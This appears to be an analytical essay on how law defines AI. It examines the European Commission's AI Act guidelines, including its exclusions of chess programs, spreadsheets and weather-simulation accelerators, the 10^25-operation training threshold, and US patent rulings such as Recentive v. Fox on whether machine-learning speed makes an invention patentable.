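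Most parts of the definition exclude very little software. Every program runs on a machine, and "may adapt" makes adaptation optional. A program has enough autonomy if it can produce an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly. Arguably even a pocket calculator does this, because the person pressing the keys doesn't know the answer in advance. The Commission therefore relies on inference to separate AI from other software, and calls it a "key, indispensable condition".

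The Act refers to inferring *how* to generate outputs, which the Commission takes to include the way developers build a system. A calculator derives an answer from its input, but its programmers write out the steps of multiplication themselves. The developers of a spam filter give it emails that people have labelled, and it learns from them how to classify new ones. On this reading, the origin of a system's procedure helps determine whether the system is AI, and the speed of its chip is irrelevant.

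A system can also qualify as AI without learning from data. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. But the same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Lawyers writing for the blog Data Protection Report see a contradiction, since people write the rules in both cases.

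### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They aren't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies have a strong reason to read them, since software that isn't an AI system falls outside much of the Act, including prohibitions that carry fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

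| Paragraphs | Examples outside the definition | The Commission's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42–45 | Learned models that speed up established optimisation methods or weather simulations | They improve computational performance, not decision making |
| 46–47 | Databases, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions or only present data |
| 48 | A chess program that uses minimax search | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
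| 49–51 | Predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

The easiest case is a database or spreadsheet that follows instructions people wrote. This kind of data processing doesn't count as AI, however fast it is. One of the Commission's examples is a query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. A database may check a hundred million records to answer it.

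In paragraphs 42 to 45, the Commission even excludes some systems that learn. Weather simulations are slow partly because clouds and turbulence are complicated. Forecasters can speed them up by training a network to approximate those parts and feeding its estimates into an established physics model. The Commission places such a system outside the definition. A network that learned to produce the entire forecast would presumably fall inside it, even if it used the same technique and chips.

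The Commission's position is stricter than the program-only view, under which the weather network's speed would count as an AI capability because the network saves time on unchanged hardware. The Commission's choice makes less sense as an account of what AI is than as part of a law about risk, where it makes some sense because getting much the same forecast sooner creates few new dangers.

### Is a chess program AI?

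The chess program in paragraph 48 uses *minimax*. It looks ahead and picks the move with the best outcome for itself, assuming its opponent replies as well as possible. Deep Blue used an elaborate version of this search, so under the Commission's reasoning it probably would not count as AI either, even though it ranks high on Google DeepMind's scale for narrow AI.

The exclusion is hard to defend because in paragraph 39 the European Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, and minimax is a search method. The Commission also counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and their rules came from doctors much as a chess program's rules come from chess players. In paragraph 55 it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the ones it counts as AI.

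The lawyers at Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples. They suspect that the Commission means to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, regardless of who wrote them. That would explain why spreadsheets are excluded, but not why the chess program is, since a good chess program is complex.

A small change can also affect whether the law treats a chess program as AI. Stockfish could already beat every human player before 2020, but it probably only began to count as an AI system that year, when its developers added a trained network for scoring positions.

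The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, criticised the guidelines within days of their publication. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it noted that the Commission admits the excluded optimisation models can infer but still calls their work "basic data processing". According to recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL argued that any one of these three should be enough.

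ICCL also objected to two of the Commission's reasons. The first is that long-established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL called this reason bizarre and said that how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. The second is that some machine learning falls outside the definition "due to its performance", because a basic statistical rule would perform as well.

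That criticism is convincing, at least if the definition is meant to identify a kind of technology. A method could stop being AI just by getting old, as programmers came to think A* search had. The AI effect would then be part of the official guidance. The lawyers at Data Protection Report offer a practical defence, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. Age is relevant to that aim, but old systems can still do harm.

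The stakes are clearest for logistic regression, a long-established method of estimating probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower won't repay. The Commission mentions it among the optimisation methods in paragraph 42. Data Protection Report's lawyers thought this could take many credit-scoring and insurance systems out of the Act's rules for high-risk AI. ICCL read the paragraph more narrowly and argued that the Act still covers logistic regression when it helps decide, for example, who gets public benefits. The narrower reading fits the text better because the paragraph is about systems that improve or speed up optimisation, not decisions about people, though a bank could reasonably be unsure.

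When the Commission adopted the guidelines in July, it kept the sentences that ICCL had criticised. A year later, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In its opening explanation, legislators justify a narrower definition of "safety component", which leaves out AI that only optimises performance, but they don't mention any change to the definition of "AI system".

The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet on what counts as an AI system, but its answers in two Bulgarian cases may settle some of this. In November 2024, a Bulgarian court asked it about a telecoms company that was suing a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees came under the AI Act's rules on automated decisions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making*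 (2025). The other case concerns software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, as MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) describes. One of the ten questions in that case, listed in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, is whether the expert must explain every calculation, including "elementary calculations".

### Ten septillion operations

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. The strictest apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

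Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 70 billion weights, trained on 11 trillion words (about 14 trillion tokens), would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, but training the model on twice as much text would put it over.

The rule is compatible with the definition of an AI system, which ignores the amount of computation, because the two serve different purposes. The definition determines what kind of software the Act covers, while the threshold sorts models that are already general-purpose AI, with computation as evidence of capability. A doctor can treat a high temperature as evidence of infection without defining infection as heat. At its 2020 speed, the Fugaku supercomputer could perform 10²⁵ operations of conventional weather simulation in about nine months, but this wouldn't produce a general-purpose AI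 model.

The threshold also doesn't depend on speed. It is based on the total number of operations used in training, so a company that trains a model over three years on slow chips reaches the same figure as one that does the same training in a month on fast chips. The operations a model performs when people use it don't count toward the threshold.

Training computation is useful evidence of capability because larger training runs have usually produced more capable models, and because a company can estimate the figure before anyone tests the model. But the evidence gets weaker as methods improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model three years later with about 4 × 10²³ operations. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a larger one, as the searchless chess model learned from Stockfish, and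 so benefit from computation outside its own training run.

The legislators allowed for such errors. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. These provisions would be unnecessary if the Act equated capability with 10²⁵ operations.

### Faster on a computer

American patent judges have considered computing speed for much longer. They don't allow patents on abstract ideas, such as mathematical formulas or basic business practices, because a patent would let one owner control something everybody needs. Since the Supreme Court decided Alice v. CLS Bank in 2014, they have used a two-step test. They first ask whether a patent is directed to an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an "inventive concept" that turns the idea into a patentable application.

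Using an ordinary computer to work faster doesn't make an abstract idea patentable. In Bancorp v. Sun Life (2012), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, rejected patents on managing life insurance policies, even though a computer could do the calculations more efficiently. In Content Extraction v. Wells Fargo (2014), a patent owner argued that no human mind could process the stream of bits from a scanner. The court still found the patents abstract, because people had always read documents, picked out the relevant information and stored it.

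However, speed that comes from a better program can count towards a patent. In Enfish v. Microsoft (2016), the Federal Circuit accepted patents on a new way of organising a database that made searches faster and used less memory. The judges reasoned that the design improved how the computer itself worked. The distinction resembles comparing programs on the same hardware. A better database design runs faster on the same machine, while the insurance patents mostly relied on the machine's existing speed.

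### Recentive's television schedules

In April 2025, the Federal Circuit applied the rule about speed to machine learning for the first time, in Recentive Analytics v. Fox. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes television stations in different areas should show. The court found that the patents covered an abstract idea and added nothing inventive. *"Do it on AI" claims are Abstract Ideas* (Crouch, 2025) notes that the decision is limited to patents that use generic machine learning on new kinds of data without disclosing any improvement to the models. The judges said that machine learning may lead to patentable improvements.

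They also held that Recentive's methods did not qualify for patents just because they "perform a task previously undertaken by humans with greater speed and efficiency". Recentive disagreed in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) to the Supreme Court, arguing that its schedules were more accurate and responded better to changing conditions, and that machine learning can find patterns that neither people nor earlier programs could.

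If Recentive was right about its schedules, they were better as well as faster, and an argument about speed doesn't address their quality. But the court also reasoned that Recentive hadn't improved the learning methods it used. A customer may get excellent schedules from a standard machine-learning program, but most of the credit belongs to whoever developed the program. Recentive did choose the data and the goals, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that deserves a patent.

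The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025. By then, the US patent office's appeal board had rejected a different application, for a way of training a machine-learning model, and the head of the office had revived it. According to Recentive's petition, he warned against treating all machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm. His decision is compatible with the Recentive ruling if the applicant had improved the training itself.

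### A comparison no mind could make

The Federal Circuit has since applied similar reasoning to other software. In February 2026, it rejected a patent that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute had asserted against Amazon's Alexa. The patent used case-based reasoning, an established AI technique, to interpret requests in ordinary language. *The Recentive Ratchet* (Crouch, 2026) describes this as an application of the Recentive rule, even though the technique was different.

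Two days later, the court rejected patents on software that compares computer chip designs. The software first puts the designs into a standard form so that it can recognise parts that do the same job but look different in the code. In *Oasis Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc.*, Judge Alan Lourie (2026) wrote that a human mind can perform this kind of comparison and considered it "immaterial" that human minds can't "digest the data like a computer". The patent attorney Michael Borella (2026) called the reasoning internally inconsistent because the court said a human mind can perform the process while dismissing the fact that it can't.

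Lourie's position is consistent if he meant that a person could do the same kind of work on a small design, or on a large one with unlimited time. But that reasoning is too broad, because a person with enough paper and time could carry out the steps of any program, including the database design in Enfish. Comparing software with a human mind can show that a patent owner is relying on speed alone, but to recognise a real invention in software, judges need to ask whether it makes a technical improvement.

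Other decisions in 2026 went against patent owners. In March, the Federal Circuit held in a case about a Columbia University patent on detecting malicious software that comparing data with a model to find anomalies is an abstract idea (WilmerHale, *Federal Circuit Patent Watch*, 2026). In September, it reversed a lower court and rejected patents on calculating profitability (Esfandiari, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*, 2026). On 16 November, the Supreme Court turned down two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026), though declining to hear a case doesn't mean that the justices agree with the lower court. Senators have been considering a bill that would make more inventions eligible for patents.

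### What lawmakers and judges are deciding

European legislators defined AI systems to decide which software needs special rules. Software that learns its own procedure can make mistakes that its developers didn't foresee and can't easily explain. A spreadsheet error can also do serious harm, but an accountant can usually trace it to a formula. The legislators set the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to find the few models that might pose large-scale risks. American patent judges decide whether an applicant has contributed enough to deserve a temporary monopoly.

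None of these decisions requires a judgement about whether a machine is intelligent, so different laws can treat the same system very differently. Recentive's scheduling software would probably count as an AI system in Europe because it learned from data, but Recentive lost its patents in the United States. The weather network falls outside the European definition because it only speeds up a simulation, but its inventors might get an American patent if they had found a better way to approximate clouds.

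Patent judges also decide what to credit to people, whereas the dispute over computing speed is about what to credit to a machine. When they find that an inventor added nothing to existing machine learning, they aren't judging how capable that machine learning is. European officials can change what counts as AI by editing a document. If the Commission deleted paragraph 48, it could start treating minimax chess programs as AI systems, even though the programs would play exactly as before.
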